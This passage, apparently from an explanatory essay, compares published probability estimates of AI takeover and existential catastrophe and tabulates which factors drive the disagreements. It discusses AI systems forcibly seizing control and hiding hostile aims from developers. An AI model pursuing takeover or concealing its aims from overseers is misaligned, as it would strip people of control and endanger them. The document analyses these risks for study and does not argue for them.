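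The argument about deadlines is stronger. Several of the obstacles in Vermeer's account exist only because people are still resisting, hiding or monitoring what the AI makes, and most of these would weaken after a takeover. The first obstacle would remain, because an AI in full control might have no wish to kill anyone. RAND's verdict therefore applies to mass death during the struggle, and much less to what would happen to people afterwards.

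### Which factors the disagreements concern

| Estimate | Event and end date | Method | Result | What it depends on most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI, by 2070 | Six steps | 5%, raised in 2022 to over 10% | Whether safe AI is hard to build (A), and whether people can recover after great damage (C, R, H) |
| Superforecasters, 2023 | The same | The same six steps | 1% | Recovery after great damage (C, R, H) |
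| Shulman, 2023 | Forcible takeover, no end date | Personal judgement | 20 to 25% | Whether developers catch hostile aims in time (A) |
| Concerned group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI, by 2100 | Group debate | 20% | Early arrival and dangerous goals (A) |
| Sceptical group, 2023 | The same | The same debate | 0.12% | Slow change (A), and continued need for human work (R) |
| RAND, 2025 | Extinction | Physical limits of three routes | Very hard, not impossible | Reaching the last survivors, which takeover doesn't require |

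Shulman hopes that people will prevent AI systems from having hostile aims, or discover those aims before an attempt gets far. The superforecasters' answers imply instead that AI systems may well do enormous damage but that people will almost always stop them afterwards. Someone who shared both kinds of optimism would have a very low estimate, and someone who shared neither would have one closer to Soares's.

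The same evidence can therefore change one estimate a lot and another hardly at all. A reliable way to read an AI's aims from its internal workings would sharply lower Shulman's figure but could lower the superforecasters' figure much less, because theirs is low for other reasons. A power station running for a year without human staff would be a reason to raise the superforecasters' 5% at step 5. It should change Shulman's figure less, because in his main scenario people build the automated industry themselves.
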